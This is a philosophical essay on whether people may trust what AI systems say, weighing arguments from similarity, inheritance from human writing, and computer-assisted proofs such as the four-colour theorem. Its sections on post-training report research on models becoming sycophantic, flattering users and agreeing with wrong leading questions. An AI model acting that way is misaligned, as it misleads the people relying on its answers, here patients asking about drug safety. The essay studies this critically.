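He also lists differences. Humans have beliefs and intentions, can be sincere, suffer the consequences of their mistakes and have relationships with one another. AI systems have training data and post-training, are vulnerable to tampering by hackers, and may reflect the biases of the people who built them.

For example, Bell asks how a layperson should choose between two AI systems that disagree about a subject the layperson doesn't know. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the same problem for human experts, and the evidence he recommends includes the experts' past records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Bell argues that each kind of evidence matters because it bears on whether a source is likely to be right, and that none of the listed differences changes this. His argument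 is convincing for records and bias but more doubtful for agreement. As Zagzebski insists, agreement counts for much only when the sources reach it independently, and two AI systems may not do so if they learned from much the same text.

The method also allows for revision. The philosopher John Hardwig proposed that laypeople may defer to an expert only if, among other things, they have not done the expert's reasoning themselves. The most direct translation to AI is that people may defer to a system only on tasks that no person, and no system whose workings we can follow, has done. Bell points out that this would excuse someone for deferring on a task that was trivially easy to check, if they had never tried it. He suggests going back to the case of the human expert to find the condition that the translation missed.

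No feature in the table is both visible at a glance and closely tied to accuracy, which is a problem for a patient who wants a reason to believe the system before anyone has checked it. The patient can see immediately that an answer sounds human and suits the listener, but these features are only loosely tied to being right. To judge the system's competence and track record, which are very closely tied to being right, the patient would have to look into its past answers.

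Fluency is such a feature in people. They usually learn to speak fluently and precisely about a subject like blood clotting by studying it, so their fluency is evidence of knowledge even though it doesn't produce it. A language model, however, learns to produce well-formed text on every subject at once, and it writes as smoothly where its information is poor as where it is good. This difference breaks the link between fluency and knowledge, so it is the kind that Hesse's last condition rules out.

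One of the listed differences may matter in the same way. Doctors take care partly because dangerous advice can lose them patients and their licence, and because they have to live with what happened. The system faces none of these consequences, but its developer does and may take care on its behalf, which could play the same role.

One objection to Bell's method is that it helps only with questions whose answers are the same for people and machines. Bell calls these questions "easy", though they may be hard to answer, and contrasts them with "hard" questions, whose answers depend on how a system works inside. His example of a hard question is what characteristics a language model must have for its outputs to justify belief. He replies that every method has limits, that the easy questions still matter, and that knowing which human role a system plays can suggest what properties it needs to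 play it. This is a fair defence of the method. But whether the patient should believe the answer about ibuprofen, and what about the system would make that belief reasonable, are close to his example of a hard question.

The other objection is that the method encourages anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to things that lack them. Bell answers that philosophers can reason as if a system were a person without believing that it is one, and that the method requires them to look out for differences. He admits that it may distort a question about machines to fit a human pattern, but thinks the benefits outweigh that risk.

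The default is the weaker part of the argument. Hesse's last condition requires only that nobody knows of an essential difference. When the new case is a human stranger, not knowing of one is strong evidence that there is none, because we have lived among human beings all our lives and would probably have noticed. With a new AI system whose steps nobody can follow, it may mean only that nobody has found a difference yet.

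### Whether AI systems hold opinions

Foley argues that a stranger's holding an opinion is itself a reason to share it. If an AI system holds no opinions, the patient has no reason of this kind to trust it.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have opinions. Cappelen and Dever think they do. Bell presumes for now that they have no genuine mental states, but accepts that the evidence might change. Murcia Carbonell thinks current systems reproduce belief-like behaviour without having beliefs, but says this matters little to his question. A system that does not understand the word "cancer" may still find cancers on a scan as accurately as an experienced oncologist.

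Asking the system about its inner states is not much use either. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) describes what he calls a credibility trap. Training influences whatever a system outputs about its inner states. If developers train it to deny having experiences, the denial may be mere compliance. Its answer is just as suspect if they train it to claim experiences or express uncertainty.

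The similarity argument doesn't need the word "belief". Zagzebski sometimes states it as a presumption in favour of the output of a person's faculties, and AI systems also have outputs. But the argument is hard to make without the reason human beliefs count as evidence. People generally want to know the truth about their surroundings, act on what they believe, and often find out when they are wrong. Someone who believes that a frozen pond will bear their weight, for example, may walk on it. The similarity argument relies on the stranger's opinions being formed this way. A language model's sentence may instead come from a process that rewarded text that was likely to appear next or that pleased the reader, which is often but not always true.

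Foley reports an argument of Davidson's that might give another reason for some trust. Suppose a visitor hears an unfamiliar word whenever a rabbit runs past. The visitor can take the word to mean "rabbit" only by assuming that the speaker has seen the animal and is right about what it is. If the speaker might be wrong about everything, the word could mean anything. In general, we can attribute beliefs to a creature only by assuming that it broadly agrees with us. So anyone who trusts their own beliefs and attributes beliefs to an AI system would have to regard most of the system's beliefs as true.

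Even if this argument is sound, it gives the patient very little reason to trust the system about warfarin. A system could agree with its interpreter on most things and still be completely wrong about one subject. If 950 of its thousand beliefs were true, the fifty false ones could include everything it believed about the drug. The agreement also has to be about matters on which the interpreter already has views, and the patient has none about drug interactions.

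The argument also has less force here than with the rabbit because the patient doesn't need to interpret the system from scratch. The visitor has to assume that the speaker is right in order to understand the word at all, whereas the system writes in English, which the patient speaks, and uses words with their usual meanings. The patient can therefore understand the sentence "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" even though it is false.

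Cappelen and Dever describe language models as "philosophical aliens" and think there may be minds whose thoughts do not have the same kinds of content as ours. A system might, for example, use "safe" to mean something like "what most medical writing treats as harmless". For old and well-studied drugs, this would nearly always match what a pharmacist means. For a new drug, or one that most writers were wrong about, it wouldn't, even though the word would be the same. Davidson's argument leaves little room for thoughts that we could not in principle interpret, but it doesn't rule out a small mismatch of this kind. To find one, people would have to compare the system's use of a word with their own in unusual cases.

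### Whether machines can assert anything

A patient can blame a doctor who gives bad advice. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine cannot be blamed in this way, and that this makes a fundamental difference to what its output can do. Their argument rests on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which a speaker who asserts something commits to defending it if challenged, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but does not run, and who has not grasped what the words commit a person to.

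Only someone who can bear responsibility can make a commitment of this kind, and nearly everyone who writes about the ethics of AI agrees that machines can't bear it. Sparrow and Flenady explain this by the connection between responsibility, punishment and remorse. We tell real remorse from annoyance by a person's face, voice and manner, and a machine has no such face or manner to read. They add that readers may reject this explanation, as long as they agree that machines bear no responsibility. It follows that machines do not assert or testify, and that their outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a human being vouches for the machine.

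Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is stronger than their example supports. Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to reliably squawk "That is red!" in the presence of red things. He thinks the parrot doesn't describe anything, but that we can still conclude from the squawk that something red is there, because the two go together. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and they compare AI outputs to the parrot's squawks. So a person who has watched a machine long enough to see that it is usually right may believe what its output indicates, though that person is responsible for the belief.

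The argument rules out taking a machine's word for something merely because it is the machine's word, and this is the part that matters for the patient. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, nobody can reasonably take the universalist's attitude to a machine.

Their account of vouching supports a similar conclusion. The person who vouches for a machine need not understand how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has observed the machine over time and found it reliable. If others then challenge a claim, evidence of the machine's reliability would be a justification, whereas "the machine said so" is only an excuse. But they worry that people will hold someone responsible for outputs that person could not check, and that a community may accept a system it later regrets using. They argue that a good record of accuracy would not be enough to justify predictive policing,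 because whether to use it also depends on what policing has done to the people under suspicion.

Sparrow and Flenady also use a traffic light to show what a language model lacks. When they wrote, ChatGPT could report that anything red is coloured but could not stop at a red light. Some AI systems now drive cars and stop at red lights, so the case against machine assertion has to rest almost entirely on responsibility. It is hard to see why responsibility should decide what the patient believes. The stranger at the bus stop is a responsible adult, but the patient will probably never see them again. A company that sells an AI system has a name, an address and something to lose, though its many employees and suppliers may make it hard to establish who was at fault.

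Other philosophers would rather change the vocabulary. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that machines fail three requirements that standard accounts set for a testifier. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as rational and responsible, and be something that can be trusted in the sense that involves betrayal. Yet people do form beliefs from what machines produce. He reports that Fricker herself calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", but holds that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automatic still has the same basis for believing it.

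Freiman therefore introduces the term "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person gains knowledge of something by AI-testimony if four conditions hold:

1. The system's output states it, or the person can infer it from the output.
2. An AI system generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human being directly involved.
3. The person experiences the output much as they would experience a human being telling them the same thing.
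4. It is true.

Freiman's definition separates a chatbot's answer from a text message that a phone reads aloud, where the words are the sender's. Bell objects that it may exclude an essay that a student chose from several written by language models, although a professor could learn from it in much the same way. A more serious problem for anyone deciding what to believe is that none of the four conditions requires the system to be reliable, so a lucky guess in a human-sounding voice would count as a source of knowledge. The similarity in the definition is in how the output seems to the listener, which Bell's table has already shown to be a poor guide to accuracy.

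Rico Hauswald, whose proposal Bell discusses, instead revises the notion of an epistemic authority. Roughly, an authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that one ought to adopt the belief it suggests. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age, which reduces authority to reliability. That may be a good reason not to use the word "authority" for trees, but we are still right to believe the rings. They have no faculties like ours, no opinions and no responsibility. We believe them because people have found out how they form and have checked them against trees of known age. So a source doesn't have to be like us for us to believe it reasonably. The same can hold for an AI system, but nobody yet understands how its answers form as well as people understand how tree rings form.

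Petruzella thinks our habits already commit us to more than that. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. In his terms, people treat AI systems as informants and not as mere sources of information, but they dismiss output about the system's own inner states. He thinks consistency requires them to evaluate all the output by the same procedures, though not to give it all the same credence.

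This resembles Zagzebski's appeal to treating like cases alike, and it has a similar weakness. Someone may rely on a chatbot's answers about history because people have checked many such answers, but suspend judgment about its inner states because nobody knows how to check those. Petruzella accepts that the asymmetry is real but thinks it less decisive than it seems. In any case, people who treat a system as an informant show what they assume about it, and they may be wrong.

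### A photograph, an argument and an operation

Suppose a person gives an AI system a photograph, a short argument and a medical history. The system answers that the photograph shows a brown dog on a beach, that the argument is invalid, and that the patient should have surgery for torn knee cartilage. An argument from similarity would need a different kind of similarity to justify trusting each answer.

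A blind user who can't check the photograph could rely on a passer-by's description, because nearly all sighted people can recognise a dog. Fricker grants that other people are reliable on everyday matters like this. The system needs to respond to the features that make something a dog, as people do, though it doesn't need eyes to do so. If most of the animals in its training pictures of beaches were dogs, it could instead say "dog" because of the sand and sea. It would then be right about this photograph and wrong about a sheep on the same beach. So the user needs to know whether the system's answers change when the animal changes and stay the same when only the background does. A single correct description doesn't establish that, and neither does the system's use of the same words as a person.

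The argument is that everyone who takes warfarin needs regular blood tests, Maria needs regular blood tests, and so Maria takes warfarin. To judge it, a person needs only Fricker's core faculties of inference and short-term memory, and their surroundings make no difference. The system therefore has to resemble the user only in these faculties, and it may well. But the user hardly needs to rely on that similarity. If the system adds that Maria might need the tests because she has diabetes, the user can see that both premises would then be true and the conclusion unsupported. The user then rejects the argument on their own judgment, and the system has only drawn their attention to the flaw. If the argument ran to three hundred pages, the user would have to rely on the similarity more.

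Most patients can't use their similarity to the system as a reason to trust it about the operation, because BP2 starts from what explains the user's own reliability, and most patients aren't reliable about knee surgery. A surgeon could apply BP2, and might attribute their own good judgment to having examined hundreds of knees by hand, followed patients for years afterwards and learned which ones regretted the operation. The system may have information from far more cases than any surgeon will see, but it hasn't felt how this knee moves, and whether long-term results were used to correct it depends on how its developers trained it. The system shares only some of the surgeon's features, and nobody can tell by reflection whether those are the ones that matter.

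The recommendation also depends on how much pain and time off work the patient would accept for a better chance of running again. A surgeon, being human, knows roughly what pain is like, which the system may not, but still has to ask the patient what they would accept. Somebody also has to take responsibility for operating. To justify following the recommendation, a surgeon would need to know how patients with similar knees had fared when the system recommended surgery and when it advised against it. The fact that the system writes like a colleague would not be enough.

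## Whether trust in human authors carries over to systems trained on their writing

The influence argument may apply more widely than the similarity argument, because it doesn't require two minds to work alike. Foley thinks we should give weight to our contemporaries' beliefs partly because they learned from the same sources as we did. Developers train language models on books, articles and websites from which users also learned much of what they know.

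### What a model could inherit

The best argument for giving a language model some initial trust starts from trust that people already have:

1. People reasonably give human writing some prima facie credibility, even when they know little about the author.
2. A language model's answers come from an enormous amount of human writing.
3. Whatever made that writing credible largely survives the training.
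4. So the model's answers have some prima facie credibility too.

An egoist would reject the first step, though most people act on it whenever they look something up. The third step is the doubtful one. Hila (2024) comes close to asserting it in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holding that these models "reliably transmit information whose reflective basis has been established in advance", meaning that people worked out the reasons earlier and the model passes on the results.

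Some evidence supports extending trust in human authors to systems trained on their writing. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact occurs in the training text, the more likely a model is to recall it correctly. Models should therefore be good at recalling facts that every textbook repeats, probably including the warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

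Training may favour the truth even when it is no more common than error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models gave the correct solution 59%, measured against every error that could have occurred, while the three smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. But when all the errors of a given type came from a single false rule, even the largest model gave the correct solution 48.8%.

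This resembles Zagzebski's point about independence. People who err independently tend to make different mistakes, and a model can apparently learn to discount those mistakes. It has much more trouble with a mistake that everyone makes.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that the third step needs more than a model's answers descending from human writing. Human writing is often reliable because people check claims against the facts and correct them. Authors and editors also revise propaganda, but they do so to persuade an audience or satisfy a party, and a model trained on it would inherit the results. The third step therefore also requires that the effects of corrections made against the facts survive both the choice of training text and the training itself.

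### Claims that nobody made

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that a language model is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. The psychologist Alison Gopnik is its best-known defender. One objection is that language models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can get its meaning from old ones. They imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name at random. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new but meaningful, because its words and grammar came from people who meant something by them. Language models are much more elaborate, but their sentences are meaningful for a similar reason, since training makes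 them sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

The sentence about Obama is also false, so it inherited its meaning but not any credibility. Suppose a leaflet recommends paracetamol as the first choice of painkiller for people who take warfarin. The program could turn it into a leaflet that recommends ibuprofen, advice that could kill someone even though every word came from a competent pharmacist.

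*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that pre-training leads to false statements even if the training text has no errors. The problem is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pre-trained to invent at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid such errors, so post-training could reduce them by rewarding models for admitting ignorance.

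Reynolds expects a similar weakness with quotations, reference numbers and lists of authors, because training on text preserves the general patterns of scholarly writing better than its details. But readers would use those details to check a claim.

Lederman and Mahowald also give a reason to think that language models are more like librarians, who have beliefs and intentions of their own, than like libraries, which only pass on what others wrote. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died on the scaffold. The description is recognisably of Robespierre. Probably no earlier text used that name for him, and so the model didn't inherit the connection from its training data. The easiest explanation is that it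 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, so the example is some evidence that language models have them.

Comparing a language model to a library or a librarian doesn't show that a patient can trust the model because they trust the people whose writing it was trained on. We trust a library's books partly because they stay as their authors wrote them, but a language model doesn't preserve its training texts that way. A librarian who answers from memory may well be right, but anyone who believes the answer is trusting the librarian's memory as well as the books.

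### How common mistakes get through

Careful readers give more weight to a medical journal than to a shop that sells magnets. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, investigated what happens when a model learns from both. They asked four general-purpose language models direct and leading questions about each of twelve disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. Direct questions asked whether there was any evidence for the claim, while leading questions assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers classified the answers by hand. When asked directly, the models denied the claim 85% of the time and supported it 10% of the time. With leading questions, they denied it 54% of the time and supported it 31%.

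Three of the models were trained on public collections of text, so the researchers could search these for the source of the errors. They looked for documents in which both terms of a claim appeared close together, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each document in a sample supported the claim. In Dolma, the collection used to train one of the models, 66% of the documents that took a side supported magnet therapy for arthritis, and 61% supported a link between fluoride and cancer. These were the highest shares in that collection, and none of the three models denied either claim. The documents that supported disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

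The models' answers followed the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than the number. The Dolma corpus had an estimated 46,000 documents supporting the claim that vaccines cause autism, far more than for any other claim, but over two thirds of the documents that took a side opposed it. Debunking seems to help if enough people write it down, but fewer people write refutations of magnet therapy.

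The study put twelve claims to four models, which gives only 48 answers to each kind of question, so the 10% is about five answers. The models were also much smaller and older than those most people use now, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. But a popular mistake can look as regular as a fact, which is the problem Krestnikov produced deliberately with false rules.

More training doesn't always make a model better at recognizing truth. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and tracking what merely sounded true.

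People tend to believe what they have often heard. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) cautiously compares it to the way models judge common statements. But people also consider who is speaking, and models don't seem to have picked up this habit in its human form. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated obscure, profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader, with the same pairings of statement and speaker shown to 301 human participants. People rated the scientist 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale, but the models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve comparisons. The models marked the spiritual leader down when the statements used the vocabulary of physics, so they seem to have judged whether the words suited the speaker. The study only tested how models rate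 a source named in a question, and they may treat sources differently during training.

### Answers that please

After learning from human writing, a model is also shaped by human approval during post-training. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers tended to prefer the one that matched their own beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a mild preference can have a large effect. Developers usually train a second system to predict which answers people will like. If people like agreement, that system learns to rate agreement highly. The harder the developers then push the model towards high predicted ratings, the more it may agree with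 users, even when they are wrong.

A model can become less reliable even when its training material is meant to stay accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports this effect in models trained for warmth, although the instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer tone were to leave every fact unchanged.

Human authors want to please their readers too, but a patient can't change what is in a pharmacology textbook by asking a leading question. Asking a model "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?" invites it to agree.

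Reynolds points out that rewarding answers developers can verify doesn't train a model to seek approval. Such rewards can also make a model more reliable than the writing it was first trained on. In medicine, much depends on whether the raters looked anything up before choosing the answer they preferred.

### Judging an answer that has no author

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, asks whether a claim can be credible when nobody has asserted it. People have several ways of judging claims they meet online, and Magnus argues that all of them work badly for chatbots:

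- **Authority.** Readers believe established sources. A chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people write and no model of the world they write about.
- **Style.** Readers take expert-sounding prose as a sign of expertise, which it isn't in a chatbot.
- **Plausibility.** Readers can still reject absurd claims. ChatGPT once wrote that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But a claim that merely sounds plausible may be a guess, and a chatbot doesn't reliably mark its guesses.
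- **Calibration.** Readers test a source on what they know and then trust it on the rest, since it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ran out just where theirs did. ChatGPT gave a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a bad account of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but obscure.
- **Sampling.** Readers compare several sources. Asking several chatbots adds little, and a reader who is going to consult traditional sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot.

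These examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and the argument about authority holds up least well today, because many systems now search the web or run code before they answer. A search can also lead the reader back to a human author, as when the system links to a hospital leaflet that the patient can read. Reynolds warns that a search may return an outdated page, half a page or a passage that only resembles an answer, but the patient can at least see which of these happened.

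Without a search, finding the author is much harder. *DataDignity* (2026) presents a tool for finding training documents that support a given answer, but cautions that a good match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. So the patient may learn that some pharmacist agrees with the model, which is useful, but not whether the model got its answer from one.

The points about style and calibration have aged better, and they weaken the first step of the inheritance argument as well as the third. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, shows why with a simple calculation. Suppose that a proportion *a* of a source's statements are true, and that a reader judges each statement correctly with probability *b* and believes only those that seem true. The probability that one of the resulting beliefs is true is then

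*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If only 60% of the statements are true but the reader judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the statements the reader accepts will be true. If the reader's judgment is no better than a coin toss, the figure falls to 60%.

People who do well with blogs and newspapers may owe much of their success to noticing signs of unreliability, such as a careless style, a publisher with something to sell or a writer who sounds unsure. Iizuka points out that we don't know whether AI systems give signs of falsehood as people do. So people reasonably trust human writing together with their own skill at reading it, and training gives the model only the writing. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a language model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions but not as a credible ordinary informant,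 such as a neighbour who mentions that the road is closed.

### When one's own beliefs came from AI

The influence argument starts from a person's beliefs, and AI systems may now have supplied many of those. A woman who began asking AI systems questions at seven might, at thirty, owe them most of what she knows about medicine, law and history. On Foley's reasoning, her beliefs could not be mostly true unless the systems were reliable, so since she trusts her beliefs, she should trust the systems.

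The argument gets stronger as a source persuades people of more claims, whether or not those claims are true. It would give listeners who had believed a state radio station for thirty years a strong reason to keep believing it.

Suppose the woman has accepted a hundred answers from a system without checking them. She ends up with a hundred beliefs that she trusts whether the system is right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, so having those beliefs is no evidence of which kind of system it is. If she then checks ten of the answers independently and all ten are right, she does have evidence, because the chance of that result is about 35% with the better system and about 0.1% with the worse one.

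Foley could reply that he is asking for consistency, not offering evidence. On that reading, the argument does apply to AI. A man who bases his opinions about warfarin on a chatbot's answers but calls chatbots worthless is being inconsistent. He can fix this by either trusting the chatbot more or trusting his opinions less, and the argument gives him no reason to prefer the first.

The human version of the argument has the same fault in principle. Someone who grew up in a closed sect owes nearly every belief to it, and could use Foley's argument to justify trusting its leaders. The argument works better in ordinary human cases because people can't give up everything they learned from others, whereas the man with the chatbot can drop the opinions he got from it and call a pharmacist. That difference will shrink for people who learn from AI systems from early childhood.

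The more important difference is that those who shape a person's beliefs, such as parents, teachers, friends and rivals, contradict one another, and experience contradicts all of them. These conflicts, rather than the influence itself, give people some reason to think that the beliefs they still hold are mostly right. Experience can also contradict AI systems, for example when someone follows a bad recipe from one. But these systems learn from much the same text as one another, and some of that text now comes from other models. If one model's mistakes are repeated thousands of times in the same form in later training text, Krestnikov's results suggest that later models may not filter them out. Hila also worries that people who get reliable answers from machines have less reason to learn why the answers are right, which would make mistakes harder for them to notice.

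People will often trust an AI system without any argument for doing so. A patient asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and feels reassured because the answer agrees with what they already believe. But that belief may have come from a chatbot the year before, or from a friend who had asked one. Fricker remarks that people take in much of what their community believes by the "side-door". The agreement counts as a check only if the patient remembers where the belief came from, and often they can't.

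## Computer proofs, opaque networks and the comparison with human opacity

A patient who asks a language model about a drug usually can't find out who first worked out the answer or how the model arrived at it. Mathematicians faced a version of this problem fifty years ago, when a computer finished a proof that was too long for anyone to read. Philosophers still disagree about what entitles people to believe the result, and their disagreement bears on whether a machine has to reason as we do before we are entitled to believe it.

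### Memory as a model for machines

Suppose a mathematician needs a lemma (a smaller result on the way to a larger one) and remembers proving it yesterday. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that she may use it without proving it again or first testing how reliable her memory is. Duede and Davey defend his view in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They point out that she infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. Otherwise, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories.

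Burge calls memory a rational resource, meaning something that reasoning draws on and that a reasoner may believe unless there is a reason not to. Eyesight is another, at least when a mathematician is reading her notes or a diagram. A thermometer isn't one, because someone who reads the temperature from it is doing more than reasoning and needs evidence that it works. The right to believe a rational resource can lapse. For example, a mathematician who finds that she has misremembered three lemmas this week should check the next one she recalls.

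This right doesn't depend on being able to prove that one's memory is good. But Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that, for Burge, it does require memory to be reliable when it works normally in normal conditions. So Burge's view is more demanding than the argument that people may trust their faculties because they have no alternative.

He extends the default to other people's words. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives his reasoning: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth. His conclusion is much like Foley's universalism, but he derives it from the nature of reason rather than from consistency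 with self-trust.

Taken at face value, the principle seems to cover language models, since their answers are intelligible. One objection appeals to the normal conditions for believing people. According to Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, these are the conditions in which the ability to understand speech developed, both in human evolution and in each person's childhood. Until very recently, every speaker in those conditions was human. The right to believe can outlast a change in conditions if nobody notices the change, so a reader who mistakes a machine's text for a person's may still be entitled to believe it. But a reader who knows that a machine wrote the text has a reason to think conditions are no longer normal.

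Graham also doubts that reason alone guarantees that what people assert is mostly true. It may just be a fact about human social life that people mostly know what they are talking about and say what they think. If so, the default depends on a fact about humans, and we cannot assume it applies to machines.

### The four-colour proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to fill in any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour, provided each country is in one piece.

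Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, put the country back and give it a colour that its neighbours don't use. They found 1,834 other, more complicated arrangements of countries that can't appear in the smallest five-colour map either, and showed that it would have to contain at least one of them. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map needs five.

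A computer took more than a month to rule out the 1,834 arrangements. Duede and Davey note that the program settled only those cases and that the rest of the proof was human mathematics. They simplify the program's task to checking that each of 1,834 maps can be coloured with four colours, but this does not weaken their argument.

Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, reports that everyone now accepts the four colour theorem, and that in 2005 other researchers wrote it out in a form that Coq, a proof-checking program, could verify. But there is still no proof that a person can read to understand why four colours are enough.

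The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematics is. On his account, anyone who believes the theorem relies on the non-mathematical premise that carefully written computer programs reliably give true results. People learn this by experience, as they learn that a telescope works, so their knowledge of the theorem is empirical (based on observation) rather than a priori (based on reasoning alone). He says this knowledge is subject to "the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program", as quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*.

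Burge thinks Tymoczko is wrong to class the computer with the thermometer, because it belongs with memory. Appel and Haken's program goes through the cases as they would have, only faster and without getting tired. At any moment they could in principle have said which map it was on and how far it had got in looking for a colouring. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Because the program does Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, they may believe its printout by default, as they may believe their own memories. They infer the theorem from the reasoning the computer carried out, and the computer's reliability isn't one of their premises.

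Tymoczko's argument may also apply too widely. Mathematicians have always relied on memory and written notes, so if relying on something fallible makes knowledge empirical, most ordinary proofs are empirical too. Kai-Yee Wong credits this objection to Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, who accepted the consequence. Wong avoids it by arguing, as Burge does, that experience, such as seeing the page, can enable someone to follow a proof without being part of the justification for its conclusion.

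Appel and Haken tested their program thoroughly. Duede and Davey grant that the tests were necessary, but only to establish that the machine was carrying out the intended reasoning. Tymoczko could reply that this concedes the point he cares about, because people needed evidence about the machine before they could believe it, whatever role that evidence plays in the argument.

Burge later gave up part of his view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he came to see it as a large mistake to think that people can know things purely a priori from someone else's words, because they first have to see or hear the words. The same presumably goes for a printout. But he kept the claim that people may believe what they are told without first establishing that the source is reliable. For a patient on warfarin, whether they need evidence about the source matters much more than whether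 their knowledge would count as a priori.

Burge's argument has a further limit for most of us. The program was transparent to Appel and Haken, but nearly everyone else who believes the theorem has never seen the code, couldn't say what it was doing on a particular map, and is taking mathematicians' word for it.

### Why neural networks are different

Duede and Davey deny that the default right covers neural networks, which include language models. They use a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand the procedure it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how the code carries out that procedure. Training a network is transparent in both ways, and students often write the training code themselves. The trained network is transparent in neither way, because nobody can say in general what procedure its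 weights implement.

Suppose a mathematician trains a network on many maps that can be coloured with four colours and many that can't (the second kind can't be flat, since the theorem is true of flat maps). The network makes no mistakes when she tests it on new maps. Then she gives it the 1,834 maps, and it classifies them all as colourable. She may know which map the network is processing, but not how it is judging the map, so she can't regard it as doing her reasoning for her. Duede and Davey conclude that the network's past successes give her strong inductive support for the theorem, but not the right that Appel and Haken had.

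Even the inductive support may be weaker than it sounds, because the theorem depends on all 1,834 answers being right. If a network is correct about 99.9% of such maps and its errors are independent, it has only about a 16% chance of getting them all right.

Burge contrasts Appel and Haken's case with that of an imagined mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If the genius has been right often enough, people have good inductive grounds for belief, but not the kind of grounds Appel and Haken had. Burge's distinction therefore groups the genius with the neural network, and an ordinary 1970s program with the mathematician's own memory, so it does not separate people from machines.

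Similarity still matters on this view, but it is similarity of reasoning. A 2024 draft of *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* calls it crucial to Burge's argument that the computer exercises "the same sorts of rational capacities used by human mathematicians". This is a much narrower similarity than Foley had in mind. It doesn't require a shared body, language or childhood, and a person can establish it by reading the code.

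Human memory and eyesight are opaque too. Nobody can say how their own brain retrieves a lemma or recognises an equals sign on a blackboard. If people may rely on memory and eyesight by default, opacity alone can't rule out relying on a network.

Burge holds that in a long piece of reasoning memory only preserves earlier steps and whatever support they had. It doesn't work anything out, so there is no procedure for anyone to follow. This doesn't help with eyesight, which has to turn patches of light into symbols. A better answer for both memory and eyesight may be that nobody can follow a proof without memory and some form of perception, whereas people can do without the network. But they can also do without Appel and Haken's computer if they give up the theorem, so this answer weakens Burge's case against Tymoczko.

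### Checking a proof that nobody understands

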